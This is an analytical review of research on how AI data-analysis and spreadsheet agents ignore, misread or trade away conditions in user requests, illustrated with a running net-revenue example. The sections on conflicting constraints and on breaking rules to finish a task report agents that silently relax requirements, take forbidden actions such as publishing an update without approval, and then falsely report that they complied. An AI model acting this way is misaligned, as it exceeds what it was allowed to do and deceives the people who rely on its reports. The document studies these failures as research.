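The test scores give an upper limit on how often a model answered with advice alone. An attempt that leaves the workbook unchanged fails, unless the cells happened to be right already. With an empty prompt, Opus 4.8 failed 27.4% of the test tasks, so it can't have given only advice in much more than a quarter of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol the limit is 37.8%. Some failures surely came from wrong formulas or misplaced values, so the true rates must be lower.

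The third agent also learned the rule from SpreadsheetBench, where every task calls for an edit, so a solver never loses credit for editing a file when the user only wanted an answer. In an office where people ask for both, the same rule could lead the agent to change files it should have left alone.

### Edits that nobody asked for

Suppose the agent has filled in the Summary sheet correctly, and the user then asks, "What would net revenue be if we left internal orders in?" The agent should give the answer, 1,135, in its reply and leave the sheet unchanged. An agent that treats every question in a workbook as a request for an edit might replace the four figures in the sheet with 400, 300, 250 and 185. Someone who opened the file later without having seen the conversation would take these for the official figures, so an unwanted edit can do more harm than an unwanted explanation, which wastes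 only a little of the user's time.

Agents can also damage a file while making an edit the user wanted. The prompts that Gao and colleagues' method produced contain several rules against this. Under the SpreadsheetBench prompt, the solver must edit only the intended cells and delete any helper cells it created. Under the GDPval prompt, it must find the last row of data and add new rows only below it, never over an existing record. In the sales example, an agent that believed the list ended with East would write its total, 860, over the row for West. Another rule covers an agent that misses the last row when it counts, concludes that the file's own total is wrong and overwrites it. Like the rule against advice, these rules suggest that such errors came up in training but don't show how often.

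Losing West's row through a miscount is an execution error, because the agent meant to add a row below the data. Replacing the official figures in response to a what-if question is a misreading, and it would also break a constraint if the user had said to leave the sheet alone.

The published scores don't measure either problem well. SpreadsheetBench compares only the cells where the answer belongs, so an agent could fill those in correctly, spoil another sheet and still pass. DUET's grader is instructed to compare the whole workbook with the original and treat stray changes as defects, but Gao and colleagues use it for training, not for the final scores. To count unwanted edits, a benchmark would need to include questions that require no edit and compare the complete file before and after each question.

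### Typed values in place of formulas

Sometimes an agent edits the right cells but puts the wrong kind of content in them. For example, North's net revenue can be a formula that subtracts the returns and internal orders recorded elsewhere in the workbook, or it can be the typed number 350. Both look the same on the Summary sheet. If someone later corrects North's returns from 20 to 25, the formula's result changes to 345, but the typed number stays at 350.

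Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench*, observed this in agents that build financial models. The tasks come mainly from modelling competitions and a professional training course. In one, the agent receives a written case about the purchase of a fictional company and must produce a workbook with linked financial statements and the return on the investment over ten years. Managers who receive such a workbook want to change its assumptions, such as whether a product grows by 2% or 5% a year, and see how the return changes. They can't do that if the agent has typed in the results instead of formulas.

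Experts who inspected the workbooks found that Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to paste in values where there should have been formulas. The values were usually correct. Claude's web version did the same in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, filling the output columns with numbers it had calculated outside the spreadsheet. A test that compared only the values would have passed that work. Yen and colleagues used a judge model that also read the formulas, and it marked the workbook as impossible to audit. The judge seems fairly reliable on this point. Its verdicts on typed-in values matched the experts' in all 12 agent attempts for which the researchers published a detailed comparison, and its accuracy over 408 expert judgements of all kinds was 92%.

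The agents returned the wrong type of output, since the tasks called for a working model and they delivered its results. It is less clear that they misread the request. Yen and colleagues take the correct values as a sign that the agents can do the calculations elsewhere but fail to express them as spreadsheet formulas. An agent might also recognize that a model needs formulas but enter the results because that is quicker.

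Not every request needs formulas. A user who wants four figures for a closed quarter may be happy with typed numbers, and if the request doesn't mention formulas, either choice is reasonable. Replacing formulas with typed numbers does the most harm in an existing file, because it destroys formulas that someone else wrote and may depend on. The SpreadsheetBench prompt in DUET also requires the solver to keep formulas as formulas when it sorts or moves data.

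### Formatting slips

In a formatting slip, the agent returns the right type of output but presents it badly. North's revenue might appear as 350.00, or under the heading "Net rev." when the other sheets use "Net revenue". A practical test for telling a slip from the wrong type of output is whether the user can get what they wanted from the answer alone. A user who wanted North's revenue can get it from 350.00 but not from "North leads", which is the wrong type of output.

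Rounding is usually harmless by this test, but not always. If the agent reports the four revenues in million euros to one decimal place, they become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. East and West look equal, although East earned 40,000 euros more, and the four figures add up to 1.1 million instead of 1.03 million. This rounding is harmful because the user asked for each region's revenue and can no longer tell which of the two earned more.

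Units and number formats matter most when the file goes to someone who doesn't know the data. Yen and colleagues found missing unit labels in workbooks from the Excel agents, and a reader who sees 350 without "thousand euros" may take it for 350 euros. Excel also stores dates as plain numbers, so a cell without a date format shows 45841 instead of 3 July 2025. The value is intact, and a user who recognises the problem can fix it in seconds, but a client may see only a strange number.

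A change to a column name that a person would hardly notice can stop a program from working. If a dashboard reads a column called "net_revenue" and the agent names it "Net revenue Q3", the dashboard won't find the column. Automatic grading can be just as sensitive. Hasegawa and colleagues, for example, grade text answers by exact match. If the user specified the column name, an agent that changes it has also broken a constraint, even if the new name is clearer.

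## Ignoring conditions stated in the request

A condition can take up only a few words of a request, and an agent that ignores it can still return an answer that looks finished. In the sales example, the user wants net revenue "excluding returns and internal orders". An agent that deducts the returns but leaves the internal orders in gets these figures, in thousand euros:

| Region | Correct | Internal orders left in | Error |
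| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 350 | 400 | +14.3% |
| South | 300 | 300 | none |
| East | 210 | 250 | +19.0% |
| West | 170 | 185 | +8.8% |
| Total | 1,030 | 1,135 | +10.2% |

The total is about 10% too high and, as when an agent reports gross revenue instead of net, nothing in the sheet shows the error. The regions still rank in the correct order, but the gaps between them are wrong. East now seems to trail South by 50 instead of 90.

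### Which breaches the answer reveals

Whether a user can spot a breach by reading the answer depends largely on what the constraint governs.

| The constraint governs | Example | Does the final answer alone reveal a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which data to use | "Exclude internal orders." | Rarely, because 400 looks as plausible as 350. |
| How to compute | "Convert dollar sales at each month's average rate." | Rarely, because another rate also gives a plausible amount. |
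| How to present the result | "Use thousand euros and one row per region." | Usually, because the user can see the units and rows. |
| What the agent must not do | "Leave the other sheets alone." | Rarely. A comparison with the original file reveals changed cells, but only the trace shows whether the agent opened a forbidden sheet or sent data elsewhere. |

A user can also check constraints on data and computation by recalculating the figures from the workbook. That would expose the error in North but not in South, which had no internal orders. If no region had internal orders, an agent could ignore the instruction to exclude them and still get every figure right. The user would discover this only by reading the code, which would produce wrong figures if someone reused it for a quarter with internal orders.

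Researchers who test whether coding agents follow stated conditions have to look for evidence in several places. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 programming tasks with 2,836 constraints of the kind that developers set, such as which files to change or which tests to run. They checked some constraints against the changed code and others against the trace. The code shows whether an agent edited only the permitted files, but checking whether it reproduced a bug before fixing it requires the trace, which records the order of events.

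Across 14 combinations of model and agent software, compliance averaged 66.6% for limits on what to change, 50.1% for rules about workflow and 41.0% for rules about output and reporting. The rate for limits may be higher because an agent can often obey them by doing less. The output and reporting category includes accurate reports of which commands the agent ran, which a reader can't verify without the trace. That may explain why its rate is low even though it also covers presentation, the easiest thing for a user to check.

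Some constraints apply only in certain circumstances, so *Harness-IF* (2026), another test of coding agents, allows a verdict of "not applicable" as well as pass and fail. For example, if the user had added "write n/a for any region without sales", that instruction would not apply because every region in the data had sales.

### A formal test for violations

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give a formal definition of a violation. It belongs to AgentScope, their tool for diagnosing failed agent runs from traces. In slightly simplified notation, a violation exists if

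∃ i ∈ I, ∃ n ∈ N_output : ¬followed(i, n)

In words, at least one final output n violates at least one instruction i. I is the set of instructions that the tool extracts from the trace, and N_output is the set of steps in which the agent delivers a final output. The function "followed" returns true if the output satisfies the instruction, which a language model usually decides with a yes or no.

For the sales request, the list would contain four instructions: "exclude returns", "exclude internal orders", "write the figures into the Summary sheet" and "leave the other sheets alone". Breaking any one of them counts as a violation, so the agent that reports 400 for North fails even if it obeys the other three.

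The definition depends on judging correctly whether an instruction was followed. A judge that sees the instruction and the figure 400, but neither the data nor the code, can't tell whether the figure includes internal orders. It may also mark the instruction as followed because the agent wrote "internal orders excluded" above the table. Zhu and colleagues compared their judge model with five engineers on 480 checks, and the model agreed with the engineers on 89.4% of them. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the engineers when the agent had acknowledged a constraint in its report without acting on it. In another two fifths, the judge tended to accept partial compliance.

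The result also depends on how the tool extracts the instructions. If it treats "exclude returns and internal orders" as a single instruction, a lenient judge may pass an agent that excluded only the returns. The formula can also be too strict, because it compares every instruction with every final output. A short chat reply could count as violating "write the figures into the Summary sheet" even though the sheet is correct. Bi and colleagues avoid this problem in their explanation by referring to the instructions "governing that output", but the formula leaves the judge to work out which ones those are.

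Diagnosing an agent's failure from its trace remains hard. In a test on 303 traces, each containing an injected failure of one of ten types, GPT-5.1 read each whole trace and named the right type for 18.15% of them. AgentScope, which uses the same model but runs a separate check for each type, included the right type in its diagnosis for 45.87%. These rates cover all ten types, so accuracy for ignored instructions may differ.

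### Misjudged requirements in business analysis

In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements from data work. They invented a clothing brand, a travel agency and a software company, and wrote a hidden specification of facts about each, such as a cotton tank top developing holes after washing during certain months. They generated tables, customer reviews, advertising images and support documents from these specifications, so they knew the correct answer to every question.

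The 58 questions cover three companies. An agent receives all the questions about one company at once and writes a report. Three judge models each give an answer 0, 1, 2 or 5 points, and the median is its score. The best of five configurations, GPT 5.6 Sol running in Snowflake's agent CoCo, earned 82% of the points on average across the companies.

For four of the configurations, the researchers traced each of the 252 answers that lost points to the earliest stage that went wrong. The largest category was "requirement interpretation", in which the agent misjudges what to compute or include. It accounted for 51.5% of the 843 points lost.

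In one example, the task was to compare sales in "each affected 2024 peak period" with the same months of 2025. In its previous answer, the agent had correctly identified June to September as the peak of the tank top's defect, but it then compared sales from April to September, the whole period of the defect. The same configuration used the right months in its other two runs.

The 51.5% includes some failures to infer details the question didn't state, because a question in the benchmark may leave details implicit if the data, the other questions or common knowledge settle them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore stated conditions. The category also leaves out one of the clearest cases of an ignored condition. The question concerned support tickets that cited a document about the wrong problem, and it restricted the method by telling agents to "resolve citations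 semantically using ticket context and document content". In all four configurations, agents matched reference codes and keywords instead. They missed the most common wrong citations, which pointed to documents about a similar product with titles that fitted the customer's problem.

Kłeczek and colleagues classify this case as a "symbolic proxy", meaning the agent used a mechanical rule where it needed to interpret text or images. Such proxies account for 22.8% of the lost points. Not all of them violate an instruction, since an agent can choose keyword matching when the question doesn't specify a method. The share of points lost to ignored conditions could therefore be higher or lower than 51.5%.

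### The number and position of conditions

Agents may ignore conditions because a request contains too many of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested this by asking 15 models to write short texts under one to 12 conditions, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Software checked every condition, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

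The average share of conditions that models met fell from 72% with one condition to about 41% with eight. Each extra condition reduced the share to about 92.2% of its previous value. The share of texts that met every condition fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight conditions.

Vasileva also found that failures on different conditions were nearly independent of one another, so small failure rates on each condition add up to a large chance of missing at least one, as they do under the strict grading of spreadsheet answers. But models differ widely, which the averages don't show. If every model met each of eight conditions 41% of the time, independently, fewer than one text in a thousand would meet all eight. The actual rate was 5.7%, probably mostly because of a few strong models. GPT-5.5 still met every condition at least half the time when there were six, while 12 of the 15 models fell below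 half with three or fewer.

The evidence is mixed on whether a condition's position affects compliance. Vasileva shuffled the order of the conditions and found almost no relation between a condition's position and whether a model met it. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), however, most models complied more often with conditions near the start of a list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with those near the end. Nearly all the models complied less once a prompt had more than 15 conditions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), whose tests use 10 to 160 rules, also treats an effect of position as established. List length may explain part of the difference, since Vasileva's lists had at most 12 conditions. For a request with three conditions, like the one about net revenue, position may matter little.

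Models also struggle when conditions are spread over several messages. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of such conversations, the strongest of 14 models met every condition in 48.4% of the tasks that software could check, and the average was 25.1%. In long data-analysis sessions, which benchmarks such as LongDS-Bench and ConDABench cover, models must also keep track of earlier results.

None of these experiments varied the number of conditions in a data request, and the type of condition may matter as much as the number. In Vasileva's tests, compliance fell fastest for conditions that a model had to track throughout the text, such as sentence counts, and hardly fell for some that required only a single decision. Excluding internal orders is closer to a single decision, because one line of code can apply it to every row. Data agents may therefore handle more conditions than these results suggest,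 as long as they include each one in the code.

Agents that write code still miss many conditions. The tasks in ANCHOR have about eight constraints each. Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but passed every check in only 19.0% of tasks. The stricter measure also includes checks on the order of steps, and it counts a task as failed even when the agent rightly gives up a lower-priority constraint for a more important one.

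### When no answer meets every condition

Suppose a user asks for regional revenue without internal orders and adds that the figures must add up to 1,135, the total in last month's board report. Revenue without internal orders comes to 1,030, so no correct answer can meet both conditions. The agent should report the conflict and perhaps point out that the board's figure seems to include internal orders. Instead, it might leave the internal orders in or raise each region's figure until the total matches.

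*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often handle such conflicts badly. It tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent product on 94 tasks from seven companies. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced. In a typical procurement task, the agent receives a spreadsheet of 2,000 circuit boards with specifications and prices, and a document of requirements. It must find the cheapest combination of boards that meets all the requirements.

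When the requirements conflicted and no solution existed, most responses presented a "best effort" solution instead of saying so. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards completing the task, in which agents assume that every problem has a solution and silently relax constraints until they find one. A buyer who trusts the result could order boards that don't meet the specification.

Lu and colleagues report this finding only qualitatively, without giving the share of responses that did this or the number of tasks that had no solution. Some agents may also have relaxed a constraint by mistake. It takes some work to establish that no combination of 2,000 boards meets the requirements, and an agent that searched badly might have mistaken an invalid answer for a valid one.

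The formal test handles conflicting instructions poorly. Any proposed solution violates at least one of them, so the test can't distinguish an agent that openly gives up one condition from one that hides the violation. The judge must again decide whether a reply of "no solution exists" counts as following the instructions.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

In other tasks, the agent can finish the work only by breaking a rule, and the right response is to stop and report what remains. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 such scenarios in seven simulated organisations. In one, the user asks the agent to pay out research grants, but one payment has only one of its two required signatures, and the people who could approve an exception are away.

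The researchers ran each scenario with the rule stated in the user's request and again with the same rule in an internal document. They also compared ordinary runs with "persistent" ones, in which the agent was told to complete the task and received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. Software checked the tool logs and the final state of the system for violations.

Across 12 open models, agents broke rules stated by the user in 4.7% of ordinary runs and 8.5% of persistent ones. When the same rules appeared only in a document, agents broke them in 32.2% of ordinary runs and 43.6% of persistent ones.

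These are office tasks such as paying claims, changing settings and sending messages, so the results provide little evidence about dropped exclusions or wrong formulas. They are more relevant to prohibitions. Some scenarios forbid the agent from sharing the records of study participants who withdrew consent, or from deleting data under a legal hold, and a data-analysis agent could face the same rules. The study didn't include closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

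An agent's own report is a poor way to detect these violations. A judge model read a sample of 178 runs in which the agent had broken a rule under persistence but not without it. In 60 of them, about a third, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. In one run, the user had told gpt-oss-120b not to publish a status update without approval. The agent published it, which sent notifications to 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft.

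### Forgotten or traded away

An agent may ignore a condition because it forgot it, or because it noticed the condition but gave priority to something else. If forgetting is the main cause, the condition should be missing from the agent's plan, and violations should become more common as requests get longer. If agents knowingly set conditions aside, the condition should appear in the trace, and violations should be more common when the condition makes the task harder to finish.

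Unfinished-Bench fits the second explanation. Persistence increased violations even though the wording and position of the rules stayed the same. Persistent runs were also longer, with a median of 41 tool calls instead of 22, which gave agents more time to lose track of a rule, but half of the added violations happened before the first reminder. In the sample that the judge model read, agents cited the user's goal as a reason for overriding the rule in 83% of violations, more than any other reason. When the rule was in a document, the agent had written it down before breaking it in 87 of 98 cases.

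The same study also suggests that agents don't miss every condition by deliberately trading it away to finish the task. Even when breaking a rule was the only way to finish, and the agents were under pressure to do so, they broke rules stated by the user in only 8.5% of runs. In ANCHOR, Claude Opus 4.8 missed about 30% of individual constraints, although most of them didn't prevent it from completing the task. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but agents may simply overlook many of the constraints they miss.

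Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the causes by having a language model label 20,726 failures from their tests. The model attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent hadn't noticed, 21.9% to constraints the agent had given a lower priority, and 14.5% to partial compliance. The main cause seemed to depend on the type of constraint: oversight for rules about workflow and testing, and lower priority for limits on what the agent could change. The model inferred these causes from the text of the constraint and the judge's reasoning. It couldn't observe what the agent had noticed, and an agent can notice a condition without mentioning it.

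*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a case that looks more like forgetting. An agent working in business software had to schedule time off under a policy that allowed only consecutive days, but it ignored the policy and claimed success. The paper describes such rules as "dropped before reasoning even begins".

Vasileva's results suggest another possibility, that a model can take a condition into account and still fail to meet it. Many failed texts came close, for example with 48 words when the target was 50. Planning before writing also didn't help models meet more conditions at once. If the problem were simply that models overlooked the conditions, a plan that restated them should have helped.

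The two examples from AvalancheBench seem to have different causes. The agent compared sales for the right months in two runs out of three, and doing so took no extra effort, so the error in the other run was most likely a slip. Interpreting citations from the text of tickets and documents takes much more work than matching codes. Agents in all four configurations may have avoided that work deliberately or used keyword matching out of habit. The published account doesn't include the agents' reasoning.

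An experiment could help show why agents fail to exclude internal orders when asked to. Researchers could remove the column that marks these orders, so that the agent had to look up each customer to identify them. If agents then ignored the exclusion more often without saying so, this would suggest that they were skipping it to save effort. If they had forgotten the instruction, repeating it at the end of the request should help even when the orders are easy to identify. None of these studies ran such a test on data requests.

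## Following a prominent phrase or a familiar default

An agent may leave a condition out of its plan because another part of the request looks familiar. "Revenue by region" is among the most common requests in business analysis, and analysts usually answer it by adding up the revenue column for each region. An agent that responds only to those words in the sales request ignores "net" and both exclusions, so it reports gross revenue, 1,200 in total instead of 1,030.

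The default analysis can come from the model's training or from the file, such as a column headed "Revenue". If this explanation is right, each wrong answer should be the right answer to a simpler or more common request, and the agent should make the same mistake when it runs again. Rewording the prominent phrase without changing what the user wants should also change how often the error occurs. Most studies of data agents can check only the form of the errors and whether they repeat. Researchers have to reword the phrase to find out whether it causes the errors.

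### Textbook formulas in a workbook with its own conventions

Agents fell back on familiar analyses in several published failures from *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of 321 tasks built by finance professionals. The tasks require agents to complete financial models and templates, repair faulty workbooks and draw charts. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to about 594 cells. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, solved 34.89% of the tasks.

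In one task, Opus 4.6 had to fill six groups of empty cells in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It wrote the formulas from general financial knowledge without checking how the workbook calculated similar rows. For example, it used the textbook definition of book value per share, which is total equity divided by shares outstanding. Its formulas pointed to the wrong rows and columns, and only three of the 73 target cells (4.1%) were correct. The agent also filled some cells that other formulas needed to be empty, which broke working calculations.

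The agent relied on a familiar default here, but it probably didn't misread the request. The user wanted the cells filled, and the agent tried to fill them but missed conventions that were in the workbook. The benchmark's researchers sort failures into six categories: task misunderstanding, insufficient inspection, wrong target selection, running out of turns, format or output errors, and other. They put the banking case under insufficient inspection and wrong target selection, which were also the two most common categories among Opus 4.6's failures. Claude Code, an AI agent, assigned the labels for that count.

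The default can also come from a neighbouring cell. In a financial model of Procter & Gamble, Opus 4.6 had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio. The row below contained a different ratio, whose formula added short-term to long-term borrowing, and the agent copied that sum. The reference answer used only long-term borrowing, so in one cell the agent got 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Analysts define the debt-to-equity ratio in more than one way, so the error is less clear-cut than the benchmark's score suggests. The agent explained its reasoning for harder formulas in the same task but not for this one.

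A third case fits the explanation best, and the researchers do label it a misunderstanding. The task was to correct inconsistent font colours in a valuation model, where blue marks typed inputs, black marks formulas and green marks links to other sheets. Opus 4.6 noted this convention but then carried out a general audit, making 13 changes, mostly to formulas, and skipping the cells whose colours were wrong. In one cell that only needed a blue font, it changed the value from -0.3 to 0.3. Users often request general audits of such workbooks, and another task in the benchmark is a general audit. The agent seems to have acted on "fix inconsistencies" without limiting the work to colour, though a single run isn't enough to establish that the familiar phrase was the reason.

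### Words that turn into the wrong computation

In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) looked for this kind of error in database queries. They wrote 250 requests about finance, human resources and public safety and kept the 236 that the data could answer. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, turned each request into a query. It had column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values. All 236 queries ran without an error, but the researchers judged that 153 of them (65%) computed something other than what was requested. They sorted these failures into five classes.

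| Class | Words in the request | What the query computed | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative grounding | "severe collisions" | Collisions with at least 10 injuries | 28% |
| Process reasoning | "sustained negative balance" | Any balance below zero | 26% |
| Policy grounding | "reportable incident" | Incidents above a severity level inferred from the data | 19% |
| Role confusion | "most demanding job titles" | Job titles that appear most often | 14% |
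| Quantitative reasoning | "total amount paid back" | The loan amount plus all the payments, which counts the principal twice | 13% |

When asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by number of deaths. Suppose one intersection had four deaths in 400 collisions and another had three in 60. The agent would rank the first higher, even though its fatality rate is 1%, against 5% for the second. When asked for "unusually large withdrawals", the agent selected every withdrawal above 10,000. At a bank whose business customers withdraw 12,000 on average, this would flag many ordinary transactions.

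Not all 153 failures are misreadings. A request for "unusual" withdrawals doesn't say how unusual they must be. Mahmud and Kandogan suggest a cut-off of two standard deviations above the average, which takes the data into account but is still a choice the user didn't make. The agent can't know what counts as "reportable" without seeing the policy. Counting the principal twice may be an execution error by an agent that knew what the user wanted.

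The clearest misreadings are in the process class, which accounts for about 40 failures. In these, the request contains a word such as "sustained" or "recurring", and the agent ignores it when writing the query. The agent treats "sustained negative balance" as "negative balance", just as it treats "net revenue" as "revenue".

The failure rate was also high on requests that Mahmud and Kandogan didn't write. They found similar failures in 19 of 31 financial questions from BIRD, an established benchmark, and in 88 of 130 harder BIRD questions. But they don't report checking how well different people agreed on what counted as a failure, and they used only one agent with one older model. They call for tests with other models and designs.

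### Assumed incident windows

In *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel*, Maddi, Naval and colleagues (2026) tested agents on data recorded over time. Their tool, AgentFuel, generates artificial data containing known events, and questions whose answers follow from those events. They asked six configurations of commercial and open-source agents 72 questions about an online shop, industrial sensors and a telephone network, asking each question three times.

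The agents correctly answered 73% of simple questions, such as requests for a count or an average. They got 34% right when the answer depended on the order or timing of events, and 10% when it depended on an incident in the data. One question about the order of events was how many products users viewed while they had something in their cart. Most agents counted views without properly tracking what was in the cart, so their totals were too high.

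A typical incident question was "What was the average latency on the affected router link during the incident?" Latency is the delay in sending data. To answer, an agent has to find out from the data when the incident happened and which link it affected. Agents instead assumed a fixed time window or used the whole period, and none tried to identify what was affected. Suppose latency on the link is normally 20 milliseconds and rises to 100 for two hours of a day. The right answer is 100, but an agent that answers the more familiar question "What was the average latency?" for the whole day would report 26.7, making it look as if hardly anything happened.

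The agents also tended to give the same answer each time a question was run. Maddi and colleagues measured self-consistency, the share of a question's three runs that gave the most common answer. It averaged 76%, and they conclude that the agents don't fail at random. But that average includes correct answers, and agents naturally give consistent answers to questions they get right. The published results for three of the configurations on the shop's sequence questions include 21 cases where a configuration got a question wrong in all three runs. All three wrong answers were the same in eight cases, exactly two matched in 11, and all three differed in two. The errors do seem largely systematic, at least on these questions.

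### Misreading or missing skill

An agent can repeat an error without misreading the request, for example because it can't detect incidents. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, an agent makes an error of observation if it overlooks "during the incident", an error of understanding if it takes the phrase to mean the whole day, and an error of decision-making if it understands the phrase but chooses an easier calculation. The trace may not show which error occurred because, as they also point out, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

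Researchers can separate misreading from missing skill by spelling out the computation. If an agent ranks intersections correctly when asked for "deaths divided by collisions" but not when asked for "fatality rate", it can do the calculation but misinterprets the phrase. For a question about an incident, researchers could give the agent the start and end times and the name of the link. If it then got the average right, its earlier error would have come from not finding the incident, either because it couldn't or because it didn't try.

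Neither study reports such a comparison, but some cases are easier to judge than others. GPT-4o can certainly divide one column by another, so a lack of skill is an unlikely reason for ranking intersections by deaths. Finding accounts with a sustained negative balance is harder because the query must compare each account's balance over time. In that case, the agent may have understood "sustained" but written a simpler query instead.

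An experiment with AgentFuel gives weak evidence that the agent running o4-mini had been misreading the incident questions. The researchers used software to improve the instructions of three of the agents automatically, and accuracy on the telephone network's incident questions rose by 17%. For the o4-mini agent, the gain was 25%. Its new instructions were to answer with only a number or a short text, read each question carefully, and match the requested calculation exactly. They didn't mention incidents or how to find them, so they shouldn't have helped if the agent had simply been unable to find incidents. The evidence is weak because the gain may have come from the shorter answers, which are easier for a judge model to grade.

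### Tests that change the wording

The failures described so far are consistent with following a prominent phrase or a familiar default, but none of them shows that the phrase caused the error. The most careful experiments on this come from outside data analysis. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that had circulated online, whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answer "walk", because the short distance is prominent and the question doesn't mention that the car has to be there.

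The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability the model gives each answer. A positive score means that it prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. If it were only one influence among others, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lie lower:

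s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number. All seven models showed this second pattern. When the task required the car, the models favoured walking less, but distance still had a strong effect. Six of the seven favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

This evidence is causal because the researchers changed only the distance in the questions, and the preference changed with it. They found the same effect in 19 everyday scenarios written with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. Average accuracy across 14 models was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. If data agents work the same way, the word "net" would make an agent less likely to report gross revenue but would not rule it out, and a column headed "Revenue" would make that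 error more likely.

Models also make the opposite error, acting on a hidden condition that is absent. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the hidden condition and reversed the right choice. With the condition removed, the ten models still acted as if it applied in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time. A data agent that makes this error might deduct internal orders from every revenue figure. It would do well on a test that contained only requests for net revenue, but it would get requests for gross revenue wrong.

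The conditions in these scenarios are unstated, whereas the user in the sales example writes the exclusions out. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested the effect of stating a condition by adding either a sentence that stated it or a neutral sentence of similar length. Accuracy was 2 to 29 percentage points higher with the stated condition for all the models they report. Since the neutral sentence controls for the extra text, most of this gain must come from the content of the added sentence.

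They also examined the internal activity of two open models. A simple classifier could detect from this activity whether the condition applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, though it may partly have picked up on differences in wording between questions with and without the condition. To test whether the models used the information, the researchers replaced part of each model's activity with activity recorded when the condition was stated. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. An agent could therefore encode "excluding internal orders" and still not act on it, but the reason may differ between models.

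### Tests closer to data work

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording data requests affects models' accuracy. They had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question in four benchmarks for database queries, then ranked the paraphrases by how far their grammar departed from the original. On the most distant paraphrases, the accuracy of all six models tested fell by more than 10 to 15 points on Spider, a widely used benchmark from 2018, but hardly changed on BIRD, from 2023.

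The researchers suspect that the models had seen the older questions, or close variants of them, in training. The drop on Spider itself is causal evidence that wording matters, although people judged only a little over 85% of a sample of paraphrases to mean the same as the original. The link to training is less certain because the benchmarks differ in more than age. The results also don't show how the models failed. A model that depends on familiar wording may do worse on an unfamiliar question without answering a standard question instead.

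Other experiments, reported in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026), kept the problems the same but changed the order of the text and the material around it. Five small open models solved 89.5% of arithmetic word problems when the statements were in order, and 55.1% when the statements were shuffled together with those from other problems. Accuracy also fell when a problem appeared among others on the same topic that required a different operation. This second result supports the idea that similar material can lead a model to the wrong computation, though the effect of reordering alone is weak evidence about prominent phrases.

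*No More, No Less* (2026) reports a comparable effect in agents that work in a command-line terminal. The researchers planted distractors in places such as code comments and data files. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractors that were unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the task's general surroundings and 50% of those closely related to the task. The distractors' relevance caused the difference. But many of these agents acted on a distractor and still completed the main task, so they did something extra, whereas the agent in the sales example leaves something out.

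*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) made small changes to the inputs of data-science agents and had a judge model compare the analyses. Shuffling the variable names tended to change the conclusions most, so agents rely on the names they see. But the changes made the results more variable without pushing them in any one direction. If each familiar name called up one standard analysis, the shifts should have been more predictable. The agents' choice of main variable was the most stable step, which the researchers attribute to research questions that often dictate it.

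Two further studies are consistent with the mechanism but don't test it. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model paid much more attention (the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes) to irrelevant details in arithmetic problems when it got the answer wrong. The details may have misled the model, or it may have given them more weight because it was already having trouble with the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that keep to conventional lines of reasoning and override a user's instructions, especially unusual ones. An agent that reports gross revenue despite the exclusions behaves similarly, but describing the pattern doesn't explain it.

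### Training to finish the task

Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, a company that makes data-science software, offer a different explanation. In their view, training has taught leading models to get tasks finished, but not to pause over a suspicious result. That habit often works in programming because tests show whether the code does its job. An analysis usually has no such test, so an agent that never questions its result can finish with the wrong one. Altman and Couch base this on their experience building data agents and cite no experiment linking the behaviour to training.

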